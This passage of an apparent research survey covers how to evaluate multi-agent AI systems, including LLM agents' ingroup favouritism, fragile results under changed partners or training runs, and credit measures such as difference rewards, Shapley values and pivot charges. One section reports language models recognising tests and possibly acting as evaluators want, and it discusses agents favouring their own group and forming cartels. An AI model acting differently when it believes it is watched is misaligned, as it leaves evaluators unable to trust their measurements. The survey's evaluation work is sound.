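Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third tournament, but mainly with teammates. Six of the tournament's 15 matches were between teammates. If all matches had been equally long and Phi-4 had cooperated with rivals only 13 percent of the time, as in the second tournament, cooperating with teammates 88 percent of the time would have given its overall rate of 43 percent. So the overall rate could have doubled without Phi-4 treating rivals any better.

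Some of the increase may still have reached them. The prompt didn't reveal the opponent's identity or team in the first round of each match, and Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third tournament in that round too.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the prompts gave agents a different goal in each tournament: the highest personal score in the first, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. This may explain part of the difference. Tonini and Galke also don't compare final scores, because agents could leave matches early and so played different numbers of rounds. Their results show who cooperated with whom, but not which team gained or whether all six agents were better off.

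In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) studied where favouritism comes from in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main experiments, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave each agent separate decisions and measured favouritism as the points the agent gave to its own group's member minus the points it gave to the other group's member.

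Earlier studies had found that a group's name alone could produce strong favouritism. Chen finds that this depends largely on whether the agent can keep points for itself. When GPT-4.1 mini had to give all ten points away, the name alone added 6.2 points of favouritism. When it could keep some, the name added only 1.8, but the ten rounds of shared history added another 3.8. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, history added about 3.5 to 8 points when the agents could keep some. Most models also extended this favouritism to strangers with the same group name.

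To see how the agents used their history, Chen replaced it with scripted histories. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone divided points equally, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone divides equally | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
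| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models copied what they had seen, even when that favoured the other group. Claude Opus 5.5 was a partial exception, since it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

The mix of agents in a test matters, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. Among copies of itself, Astra divided points equally in 590 of 592 decisions, because it started that way and then saw only equal divisions. But after a scripted history in which groups favoured themselves, it gave its own group's member 5.6 points more. Astra would therefore look impartial in a test made up only of Astra agents, but a few Astra agents placed among agents that favour their own groups might well do the same.

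Individual conduct also affected the agents' choices. In another script, the member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and the outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models then favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

However, favouritism can grow even when outsiders receive more, so it doesn't measure harm. Suppose an agent keeps 6 points, gives its group's member 3 and gives the outsider 1. Later it keeps nothing and gives them 7 and 3. Favouritism has doubled from 2 to 4, but the outsider gets three times as much. Something like this is possible in Chen's data, because agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, while nearly all models kept less than 3 once they had one. But some of the models with the strongest favouritism, including GPT-5.6 Terra, gave only to their own group once they had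 a history. The evaluator should therefore report what outsiders receive as well as favouritism.

Chen also tested how groups recover from a betrayal. Over five rounds, two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. With most models, the agent then kept 8 or 9 of its ten points and didn't turn to the other group. Repair usually worked best when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits. In GPT-5.6 Terra, this brought favouritism back to 9.3 points, compared with 2.3 without repair. The reprimand restored cooperation within the group but left the outsider at most 0.35 of a point.

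None of this shows whether favouritism lowers total welfare, because the agents only divide a fixed ten points. To test that, the evaluator could make each point worth 1 to a member of the agent's group and 2 to an outsider. An agent that gave all ten points to its own group would produce a total value of 10 instead of a possible 20. Combining this with a harmless and a harmful pool would show both how much the agents' favouritism reduces total welfare and whether they avoid needless damage.

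The prompt can change the result of such a test. GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism was 4.0 points when Chen's prompts listed each agent's wealth and 6.7 points when they didn't. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history on that model, but the effect remained in the nine stronger models under every wording.

Chen's outsiders were also other agents, but in practice many outsiders are people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests how agents' favouritism changes when the prompt presents the others as humans. An evaluator who expects agents to deal with people should vary this description too, and let the agents keep something for themselves, so that being generous means keeping less.

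## Why results for learned policies change with the conditions of the test

An adoption curve describes the policies, partners and conditions that produced it. A gain for everyone may become a loss when the same kind of agent is tested with other partners, after another training run or in a larger group. Evaluators can look for signs of each of the usual causes before relying on the curve.

### Returns depend on the other players

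According to Garrido-Merchán, unless all agents share one payoff, an agent's return against the opponents it trained with measures the agent and its opponents together rather than the policy alone. Tewolde and colleagues likewise say that a model's performance on their benchmark has meaning only relative to a population of other players.

*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes a competitive game in which agents paint territory. One version of the agents won only 21.6 percent of games against an opponent that moved at random. When the researchers mixed other opponents into the training, agents from ten new training runs won between 55.7 and 93.9 percent. Even then, an agent's results against its own training partners only moderately predicted its results against the random opponent, with a correlation of 0.47.

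Training agents on everyone's reward can create a similar weakness. Leibo and colleagues trained prosocial agents this way, and defectors could exploit them. In two coordination games, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as selfish ones in training, but scored closer to random play among strangers. A developer who looked only at the training returns would have seen a gain for the whole group, but not that any defector could later take it. Clean Up, a game in which food stops growing unless players leave the harvest to clean a river, was an exception. Only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play in it.

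Changing a single partner can change the result. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120, players kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, because nearly every player paid exactly 2 units each round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round, and a group on course for exactly 120 misses the target if one player withholds 2 units.

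Results depend on the choice of scenarios as well as partners. In the Melting Pot contest, the high-scoring entries stood out in scenarios that did not require cooperation. Tešić and colleagues found this pattern in several learned policies as well as the hand-written winner.

The share of hard scenarios in a test can change which entry ranks first. Suppose entry A scores 0.9 in easy scenarios and 0.3 in hard ones, while entry B scores 0.7 and 0.6. If one scenario in five is hard, A has the higher average, 0.78 to 0.68. If four in five are hard, B has the higher average, 0.62 to 0.42.

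The main warning sign is a large gap between returns with training partners and returns with new ones. To measure this gap, the evaluator needs partners that were not used in training and that resemble those the agents will meet in use. Reporting results separately for each kind of partner also helps, since an average depends on how often each kind appears.

### Training runs can settle on different equilibria

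A game can have several equilibria with different totals. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes a game with three equilibria, none of which is the joint choice with the highest total.

Which equilibrium the agents reach can depend on where their policies start. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues studied this in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), using the stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag gives the highest return but only if both players do it, and hunting a hare is safe. They used a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts each agent's policy in the direction that raises its own return. Of 441 evenly spaced starting points, 27 percent led to the cooperative equilibrium. With a second method, in which each agent also accounts for its effect on what the other learns, the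 share rose to 42.6 percent. A program that doesn't space its starting policies evenly would get different percentages.

Two teams could therefore run the same code on the same game and honestly report opposite results. A sign of this is that totals from repeated runs cluster around two or more levels, which an average hides. If cooperative runs total 20 and the others 10, a method that cooperates in 27 percent of runs averages 12.7, a total that no run produces. The second method would average about 14.3, but a company that trains its agents once still gets either 10 or 20. The evaluator should therefore report how many runs ended in each outcome.

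Results can also depend on when training stops. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), cooperators and defectors learned how to move, and sometimes formed travelling bands. With further training, these bands could weaken, disappear or reverse. Welfare was steadier, staying below the level for random movement at all 1,600 combinations of training run and checkpoint. An evaluator should choose the stopping point in advance and check that the returns have settled by then.

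### Counting training runs, not episodes

Training runs differ, so the sample size for a claim about a training method is the number of independent runs. A thousand episodes with one trained group show precisely how that group behaves, but not what another run of the method would produce. Agents that trained together count as one run, because each adapted to the others.

If R is the number of runs and E the number of games per run, the standard error of the average is

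SE = √(σ²ᵣ / R + σ²ₑ / (R × E))

Here σᵣ is the standard deviation between runs and σₑ is the standard deviation between games in the same run. Playing more games per run shrinks only the second term. Suppose that, for win rates, σᵣ is 12 percentage points, about the same as in the painting game, and σₑ is 42 percentage points.

| Training runs | Games per run | Total games | Standard error (points) |
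|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

Playing ten times as many games barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 games over four times as many runs nearly halves it. Treating the 1,000 games in the first row as independent would give an error of 1.3, a third of the true figure.

*Territory Paint Wars* uses its ten runs as the sample. Its test statistics imply an average win rate of about 77 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 68 to 86. Leibo and colleagues trained each kind of agent only once per game, so a difference in any one game could be due to chance in that run. Their averages across 21 games are more reliable.

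Language-model agents are often already trained, so there is no training run to repeat. Huynh and colleagues count each game as one observation because its six players share a history. Running more games makes the results for the tested models and prompts more precise, but provides little evidence about other models.

### Outsiders may adapt after the test

As with the two-seller cartel, a gain measured against outsiders whose policies are held fixed may disappear if those outsiders keep learning. How much of the gain remains also depends on whether the insiders keep learning.

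Suppose three firms share a computing cluster. Jobs slow one another down, so each job is worth 12 minus the total number running. When each firm maximizes the total value of its own jobs, it runs 3. Then the agents of two firms learn to run only 2 jobs per firm.

| Test | Each insider | Outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Insiders limit their jobs, outsider frozen | 10 | 15 | 35 |
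| Insiders limit their jobs, outsider retrained | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| All three retrained, each for itself | 9 | 9 | 27 |

When the outsider's policy is frozen, everyone gains. Once the outsider retrains, it runs 4 jobs, and the insiders are worse off than before, though the total is still higher. If the insiders also go back to learning for themselves, the whole gain disappears.

The right row to use as a forecast depends on which agents will keep learning once the system is in use. The third row applies if a contract binds the two firms to 2 jobs, and the last row probably applies if nothing binds them. A gain that shrinks as outsiders continue to train is a sign that the frozen test measured only a temporary effect.

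Freezing the insiders can mislead as well. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) tests a program, DUOS, that influences how its opponent learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple learner cooperated 93 percent of the time by the 50th match with DUOS. When the researchers restarted the same learner against DUOS's final strategy, held fixed from the first match, the learner ended up cooperating only 14 percent of the time, and DUOS's reward per round was 1.37 instead of 4.39. If insiders will keep adapting in use, an evaluator who retrains outsiders against a fixed copy of the insiders' policy could miss most of their influence.

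Agents with frozen weights can still adapt. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to work out the best response to their current opponent within a single episode. An outsider with this ability may adapt to the insiders during a test in which the evaluator believes its behaviour is fixed. Comparing its behaviour early and late in an episode would reveal this.

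### Searching for the outsiders' best reply

Retraining produces one possible response, and the evaluator may want to know how much a better response could change the result. When all the other policies are fixed, finding one agent's best response is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) use this approach in *Approximate Exploitability* to measure how badly an opponent could beat a given policy in a two-player game.

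The learned search used by Timbers and colleagues gives a lower bound on how well an opponent's best reply can do, because an opponent could use any reply the search finds, but the search may miss a better one. They tested it on three simple poker strategies for which they could calculate the exact value, and compared it with an older search that uses a hand-designed poker rule. The table shows how much of the exact value each search found.

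| Fixed strategy | Learned search | Hand-designed search |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each search missed about a third of the value in one case, but the higher result in each case captured at least 98.9 percent of it. Running several different searches is therefore worthwhile.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested its agent for liar's poker, a bluffing game, against a trained opponent. The opponent won about 1.0 unit per round against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later ones. The agent had probably become harder to beat, but the paper warns that part of the drop could be because good replies had become harder to find.

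In these two-player games, one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, the response that most benefits an outsider may not be the one that most harms the total. In the cluster example, the third firm does best with 4 jobs, which leaves a total of 32. Running 8 jobs would make every job worthless and reduce the total to 0, but no firm would do this for profit. The evaluator can search for both responses, first by rewarding the outsider's return and then by rewarding reductions in the total. If the second search lowers the total by 5, the most harmful response lowers it by at least 5, but if the search finds no harm, a harmful response may still exist. With several outsiders, searching for one outsider's response at a time also misses what they could do together.

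### Poor training can look like a social dilemma

A group of learning agents may do badly because each agent gains by acting selfishly or because the agents have failed to learn. These problems need different remedies, because better incentives don't help an agent that can't find the good policy.

Training all agents on the sum of their rewards removes the conflict of interest, so if the total is still low, the likely cause is the training. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) tested this with simulated companies and investors. With more than two of each, two standard methods failed to find policies that maximised the total, while another method kept it high. The researchers suspect that as more agents contribute to one shared reward, it gets harder to determine what each agent's actions achieved.

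*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* separates the two problems in three Melting Pot games. Each agent kept a share of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The researchers started with agents that had learned to act in their own interest, then lowered the share each agent kept in steps, with five training runs for each game. The table shows the average total reward for the shares around the turning point in two of the games, each with seven agents.

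| Share of own reward kept | Orchard | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

In Clean Up, sharing raised the total up to a point, and the total was highest when agents kept a quarter of their reward. The totals were not significantly lower when agents kept less than that, though one of the five runs became unstable when they kept very little.

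The orchard had both selfish incentives and poor coordination. Sharing more of the reward raised the total from 295 to 540, so selfish incentives had been lowering it. But even when the agents shared everything equally, all seven would have earned more if one had used the policy it had learned when trained alone while the other six stood idle in a corner. Seven well-trained agents should be able to do at least as well as one, so the rest of the shortfall came from poor coordination.

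In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards didn't help and slightly lowered the total. Agents that trained with all the other players from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, and everyone did badly. This wasn't a true dilemma, because agents would generally have earned more for themselves by eating green ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and when the other players later eat the new green ones, they share the benefit. But this reward came too many steps later for the learning method to connect it with the action. Agents that first trained alone and then with more and more players did learn the connection.

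A direct test is to give one agent the cooperative policy while the others keep theirs. In the orchard, that agent always lost by cooperating, as expected in a dilemma. In the mushroom game, it usually gained. More generally, the evaluator can add up how much each agent could gain by changing its policy alone, a measure that Garrido-Merchán calls NashConv. It is zero in equilibrium, so a large value means the agents haven't finished learning.

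An evaluator who mistakes poor training for a social dilemma can also wrongly credit new behaviour with a global improvement. If the old policy was badly trained, almost any competent replacement will make everyone better off. Both policies should get the same amount of training and tuning before the evaluator attributes the gain to the new behaviour.

### The number of players, the stakes and what players can see

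In the same orchard, all five runs did well with two to four agents, but performance collapsed with five to seven, so a pilot with four agents would not have revealed the problem. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, while all the agents share the loss of future apples. Each bears half of that loss when there are two agents, but only a seventh when there are seven.

A change in risk can reverse a result even when behaviour stays the same. In the shared-pool game, Gemini's groups paid 20 units per player at every level of risk and kept the other 20. If nobody had paid, players would have kept an average of 4 units when the risk of losing everything was 90 percent, and 36 when it was 10 percent. Paying therefore left them 16 units better off on average at the higher risk and 16 worse off at the lower one.

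Huynh and colleagues also used the payoffs they had measured to calculate which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six that all play together, the agent that contributes least earns the most, so Qwen spreads. At 90 percent risk, the resulting groups reach the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if the models are chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixes between groups, Gemini spreads instead at moderate and high risk, because the failures of groups containing Qwen now lower Qwen's earnings relative to those of other models.

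Information can have opposite effects in different games. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small language model play six games for 20 rounds. They varied the number of links through which one agent could see another's past actions, from none to all 90.

| Game | What agents do | Effect of more information on welfare |
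|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Try unknown options | Tends to rise |
| Sum guessing | Try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number | Tends to rise |
| Stag hunt | Hunt together or play safe | Flat |
| Public goods | Pay into a common pool or keep their money | Falls |
| Public goods with a threshold | The same, but the pool must reach a minimum | Falls overall |
| Crowded bar | Go out or stay at home | Falls |

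In the first three games, the choices that attract an individual agent broadly serve the group too. In the other three, agents are tempted to leave the burden to others or to crowd the same place. Ilami and Heydari think that agents respond to the actions they see, so more information spreads whatever the group is already doing. In the public-goods game, the group was mostly contributing little, and it did best with no information. Ilami and Heydari had set up the stag hunt so that agents would cooperate almost regardless of what they saw.

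None of the six effects is steady. In the threshold game, welfare was 3,628 without links, 3,057 with 40 links, 3,572 with 55 to 70, and 2,793 with all 90. A test at only two levels of information could therefore show a large loss or almost none. The evidence for the pattern across the games is also limited, because it comes from one model and has a p-value of 0.05, the lowest this test can give with three games on each side.

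Before a system grows, the evaluator should test it at the size, stakes and level of information it will have afterwards. If a new behaviour comes with new information, such as a shared map, the evaluator should also run the agents with the information but without the behaviour. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell which of them caused the gain.

### Language models may recognise a test

A language model may infer from a prompt that it is being tested and act as the evaluator seems to want. It might then treat outsiders better than it would in real use, or take more from them because it assumes they aren't real.

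*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) counted how often models mentioned a test, a simulation or an artificial scenario while playing cooperation games.

| Model | Ordinary setting | Actions are public | Model is told it is being evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

GPT 5.6 Sol mentioned it in only 4 of 400 responses. These rates are minimums, since even models that had been told about the evaluation often didn't mention it. The rates also can't be compared fairly between models, because the researchers could read GLM's full reasoning but at most a summary of the others'. A model that mentions a test may still act as it would have anyway.

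Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence about behaviour. The standard prompt of Huynh and colleagues called the game a social dilemma, an obvious clue that it was an experiment. Removing the name and the moral language hardly changed what most models paid. The stated goal mattered much more in this game. The researchers added an opening that described a paid experiment in which only the player's own final payoff counted. When there was no risk of loss, and so no reason to pay, this cut Claude Haiku 4.5's payments from 18.0 units to 0.3.

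An evaluator can write several versions of the same situation, some with realistic detail and some that openly describe a test, and compare what insiders and outsiders receive in each. If the results differ between versions, the framing affects them. Matching results are weaker evidence that framing has no effect, because a model that thinks every version is a test may behave the same way in all of them but differently in real use.

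## Measuring what one agent or group costs or gives the others

An adoption curve can show that total welfare changed when some agents adopted a new behaviour, but not how much of the change came from any one agent or whether that agent's gain reduced the others' returns. To find out, the evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent. Several standard measures do this, and they can give very different numbers for the same agent.

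### Four measures on one example

Three agents share a machine that can run one job in the morning and one in the afternoon. Agent A has a morning job worth 10, and agent B has a morning job worth 7. Agent C has an afternoon job worth 7, but only 5 if A's job runs first, because A's job leaves the machine slow. The best schedule runs A's job and then C's, for a total of 15, compared with 14 for B's job and then C's.

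An agent's difference reward is total welfare minus what total welfare would be if the agent were absent or took some default action instead. If A disappears and the others do what they did before, nobody uses the morning and C gets 7. Total welfare falls from 15 to 7, so A's difference reward is 8.

An agent's externality is the same comparison, but it counts only what the other agents get. B and C get 5 between them when A is there and 7 when it isn't, so A's externality is −2. An agent's own gain plus its externality equals its difference reward, which for A is 10 − 2 = 8.

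An agent's Clarke pivot charge is the highest total the others could get without it, minus the total they get with it. Without A, B could take the morning, and B and C would together get 14 instead of 5, so A's charge is 9.

An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group when the agents join one at a time, taken over every possible order. A group's value is the value of the best schedule its members could run by themselves. Of the six possible orders, A adds 10 in the two where it joins first, 3 in the one where it joins after only B, 8 in the one where it joins after only C, and 1 in the two where it joins last. Its Shapley value is therefore (10 + 10 + 3 + 8 + 1 + 1) / 6, or 5.5.

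In the table, W is total welfare, W₋ᵢ is the welfare of everyone except agent i, cᵢ is the agent's default action, and v(S) is the value of group S.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own return | – | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Difference reward | W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | 8 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Externality | W₋ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Pivot charge | max W₋ᵢ without i − W₋ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
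| Shapley value | Average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 15 |

The evaluator needs both the difference reward and the externality to tell a local gain from a global one. A's difference reward is positive, so its job raises the total, but its externality is negative, so part of A's return comes from lowering C's.

### Why the Shapley value and the difference reward diverge

Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which three agents clear a warehouse. Agents 1 and 2 can each move 10 pallets alone, and agent 3 can move 4. Agents 1 and 2 together move 26, either of them with agent 3 moves 16, and all three move 36. Agent 3 adds 4 pallets if it joins first, 6 if it joins second and 10 if it joins last, so its Shapley value, the average of these, is 6.67. Its difference reward is the number of pallets the full team loses without it, which is the same 10 that it adds by joining last.

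In the warehouse, agents work better together, so whoever joins last adds the most. The three difference rewards are 20, 20 and 10, which add up to 50, although the team moves only 36 pallets. Much of the benefit of teamwork is lost when any one agent leaves, so the difference rewards count it more than once. Shapley values always add up to the team's total, which here is 36.

On the shared machine, A and B want the same slot, so whichever joins second adds little or nothing. If B would take over A's slot, removing A lowers the group's total by only 1, yet A's Shapley value is 5.5. B's is 3.5 even though its job never runs, because B joins before A in half of the orders. That figure is not evidence that B helped the others. The Shapley value divides a total among the agents, and an agent can have a positive share even if the total wouldn't fall without it.

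The two measures agree when each agent adds the same amount regardless of which others are present. Otherwise, there is no general shortcut for calculating one from the other. *CASI* (2026), which assigns credit within retrieval agents, proves that what each member adds alone and what it adds when it joins last don't in general determine the Shapley values.

### What takes the agent's place

The choice of default can change the sign of the result. In the three-seller cartel, each seller brings 2 units and the total, including customers' surplus, is 54. The table compares this with several alternatives for one seller. "The others" are the other two sellers and the customers.

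| What the seller does instead | What the other two sellers do | Difference reward | Externality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the market | Keep bringing 2 units each | +14 | +2 |
| Leaves the market | Collude again, with 3 units each | 0 | −12 |
| Leaves the market | Compete, with 4 units each | −10 | −22 |
| Brings 3 units | Keep bringing 2 units each | −5.5 | −2.5 |
| Brings 4 units | Keep bringing 2 units each | −10 | −6 |

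A cartel member looks beneficial when the alternative is its absence from the market, because customers would rather have its 2 units than nothing. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* uses this kind of default, setting everything the agent affects to zero as if the agent "had never existed". This default suits a decision about whether to admit an agent. To judge whether an agent's new behaviour helps, the evaluator should use what the agent would otherwise do as the default, which is the baseline already chosen.

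The table also shows how much the result depends on how the others respond. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the pivot charge is based on the best new allocation for the others after the agent is removed, whereas a realised leave-one-out reward is not. Real outsiders may not reach that best allocation, and the two remaining sellers would bring different quantities depending on whether they collude or compete. Holding the others' actions fixed measures only the agent's immediate effect.

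Effects measured one agent at a time don't add up to the effect of a group. If any two sellers would re-form the cartel without the third, each seller has a difference reward of 0, although the cartel as a whole costs 13.5 compared with competition. If instead each seller in turn switches to 3 units while the others stay at 2, the three difference rewards add up to −16.5, which overstates the damage. To measure what a group does to outsiders, the evaluator should replace the whole group's behaviour at once.

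### When a private gain implies a global one

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer call a reward factored if it is built so that an agent can't gain at the expense of the whole. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* loosely defines a reward as factored if "whenever its value increases, the overall system benefits". More exactly, a reward is factored if it ranks the agent's possible actions in the same order as total welfare does whenever the other agents' actions stay fixed.

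The difference reward meets this definition. It subtracts W(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ), which depends on the default and the others' actions but not on the agent's own action. So if the agent switches to an action that raises its difference reward by 3, total welfare also rises by 3. According to Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, this holds for any fixed default. A poor default can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is, as in the cartel, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to choose a worse action.

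The guarantee holds for changes by one agent at a time, so two robots can still block a narrow door by moving at once. For the same reason, agents that have each maximised a factored reward may be stuck where only a joint change would improve the total. The total must also include everyone affected. If it leaves out buyers, for example, sellers could raise their difference rewards by supporting a cartel. The subtracted term must not depend on the agent's own action, or the agent could gain by lowering that term.

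The Shapley value isn't factored in general. Suppose agent 1 can either specialise or work independently, and agent 2 produces nothing alone. If agent 1 specialises, it produces nothing alone and the two agents produce 10 together. If it works independently, it produces 4 alone and the two produce 8 together. Agent 1's Shapley value is 5 if it specialises and 6 if it works independently, so if it were rewarded with its Shapley value, it would choose to work independently, even though this lowers the total from 10 to 8.

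Rewarding every agent with the total is also factored, but agents find it hard to learn from this reward because everyone else's actions change it too. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 agents, each deciding whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents that received the total learned poorly. The best results came from a version of the difference reward that subtracts the average total over the agent's own possible actions. As the number of devices grew to 1,000, this reward's advantage over a simple search rose to as much as twentyfold.

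Most deployed agents have rewards that nobody designed to be factored. In a simulation, the evaluator can test how close a reward is to being factored by changing one agent's action at many points, holding the other agents' actions fixed, and counting how often that agent's return and total welfare move in the same direction.

### Replaying the same events

In a random environment, a run with the agent and a run without it may differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. To isolate the agent's effect, evaluators can save the simulation's state, including that of its random-number generator, and replay from that point with only the agent's action changed.

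Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator to measure how much each agent contributes. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire that spreads at random. To calculate an agent's difference reward, the simulator replays one step without that agent's water or firebreak. Burn scores (lower is better) averaged 20.9 percent when agents trained on these rewards and 26.6 percent when they all received the same team reward. Difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of training runs.

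Simulators often can't be restored in this way, so many methods train a critic, a network that predicts the team's return, and use its predictions to estimate each agent's contribution. Moghaddasi tested four such critics. They explained about 90 percent of the variation in the team's return, but the effects they assigned to individual actions were 9 to 42 times as large as those found by replaying to the end of the fire. When events are random, chance can change the team's return far more than one agent's choice does, so a critic can predict returns well and still badly misjudge each agent's effect. The test covered only one benchmark and one type of critic, but it is a good reason not to trust a model's estimates of individual effects merely because it predicts the team's return accurately.

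A short replay can also miss effects that come later through other agents. Moghaddasi's one-step reward gives a crew no immediate credit for moving towards the fire. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that act in a fixed order, such as a language model that writes a plan and another that writes the code. It divides an agent's effect into a direct part and an indirect part, which is the change in what later agents do. If the evaluator holds the coder's output fixed, a better plan seems to contribute nothing.

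COSAC estimates both parts from one batch of runs. It fits a regression that assigns each agent's action a separate contribution to the team's reward, then samples how later agents would respond to a different action. This needs no extra runs of the task. The basic version assumes that contributions add together, so if two agents' choices are valuable only in combination, the regression needs extra terms for pairs of agents.

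### Learning a tax on externalities

A Pigovian tax charges people for the harm they do to others, so that they take that harm into account. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to set such taxes for learning agents.

They define an agent's externality as the highest achievable total minus the total when that agent does what it actually does and all the others act optimally:

Eⁱ = Q\*(s, a\*) − Q(s, a\*₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

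Here Q is the expected discounted total of everyone's rewards from state s, and an asterisk marks the optimum. This definition measures how far the agent lowers the total below its optimum, which is different from how much the others lose because of the agent. On the shared machine, the best schedule includes A's job, so A's externality under this definition is 0 even though C loses 2.

A tax equal to the shortfall in the total reward can be too small to deter defection. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the other gets 0. The total falls from 6 to 5, so the tax would be 1, leaving the defector with 4, still more than it gets by cooperating. A tax equal to the other player's loss of 3 would leave the defector with 2 and remove the temptation to defect. The paper's printed formula also adds the shortfall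 to the agent's reward, but a tax would have to subtract it.

The experiments don't depend on that formula, because LOPT never calculates the optimum. A central tax planner observes the full state and every agent's actions. At each step, it sets the tax rate on each agent's reward and the share of the collected tax that each agent receives. It learns by trial and error to maximise the total of the agents' original rewards, with a penalty if the amounts collected and redistributed don't balance. Hua and colleagues prove that suitable rates exist if the other agents are treated as part of the environment, and that a welfare-maximising planner finds qualitatively equivalent taxes if the agents' influences on one another are ignored. These are strong conditions for a method meant to measure how agents affect one another.

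They tested LOPT on two games. In Escape Room, an agent earns 10 for opening a door, but only if one or two others give up a point each to pull a lever. LOPT quickly reached the best possible total with both two and three agents. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, it came close to the best total with two agents and did better than the other methods with five. In one five-agent episode, two agents only harvested and paid heavy taxes, one became a full-time cleaner and received large payments, and two did some of each.

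These taxes have the right direction, since cleaners help the others and harvesters rely on the cleaners. But a higher total shows only that the taxes worked as incentives. Their size could still be a poor measure of harm, just as Moghaddasi's critics predicted returns well but were wrong about the agents. An evaluator who wants to use learned taxes as measurements should check some of them against replays in which the agent's action is replaced. Hua and colleagues leave a decentralised version that needs less computation to future work.

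### Charging general learning agents for social cost

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) extends the pivot charge to agents that learn in different ways, plan over different horizons and may base decisions on everything that has happened so far. At each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action. A central mechanism carries out the joint action with the highest total value and charges each agent its pivot charge. An agent's value for an action is the reward it expects from then on, minus the charges it expects to pay later.

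Under these rules, an agent does best to report its true values if the others do too. If no values are negative, no agent loses by taking part. The model can include something that is affected but can't act, such as a shared stock of fish, as an agent with no actions. It could include outsiders in the same way if someone can estimate their losses.

In one example, a factory can make one unit of a product in each of two periods. Three customers value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and the third doesn't arrive until the second period. The mechanism serves the first two and charges each 60, leaving them net gains of 40 and 20. The charges total 120, but only the third customer goes without, at a loss of 60. That customer would get a unit if either buyer were absent, so both buyers pay for the same loss. An evaluator who added up the charges would report twice the harm that the two buyers cause together.

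These charges are based on an agent's absence from the current step only, while other designs remove the agent from that step onward. The first approach suits an evaluator judging a single action, and the second suits one judging the agent's continued presence.

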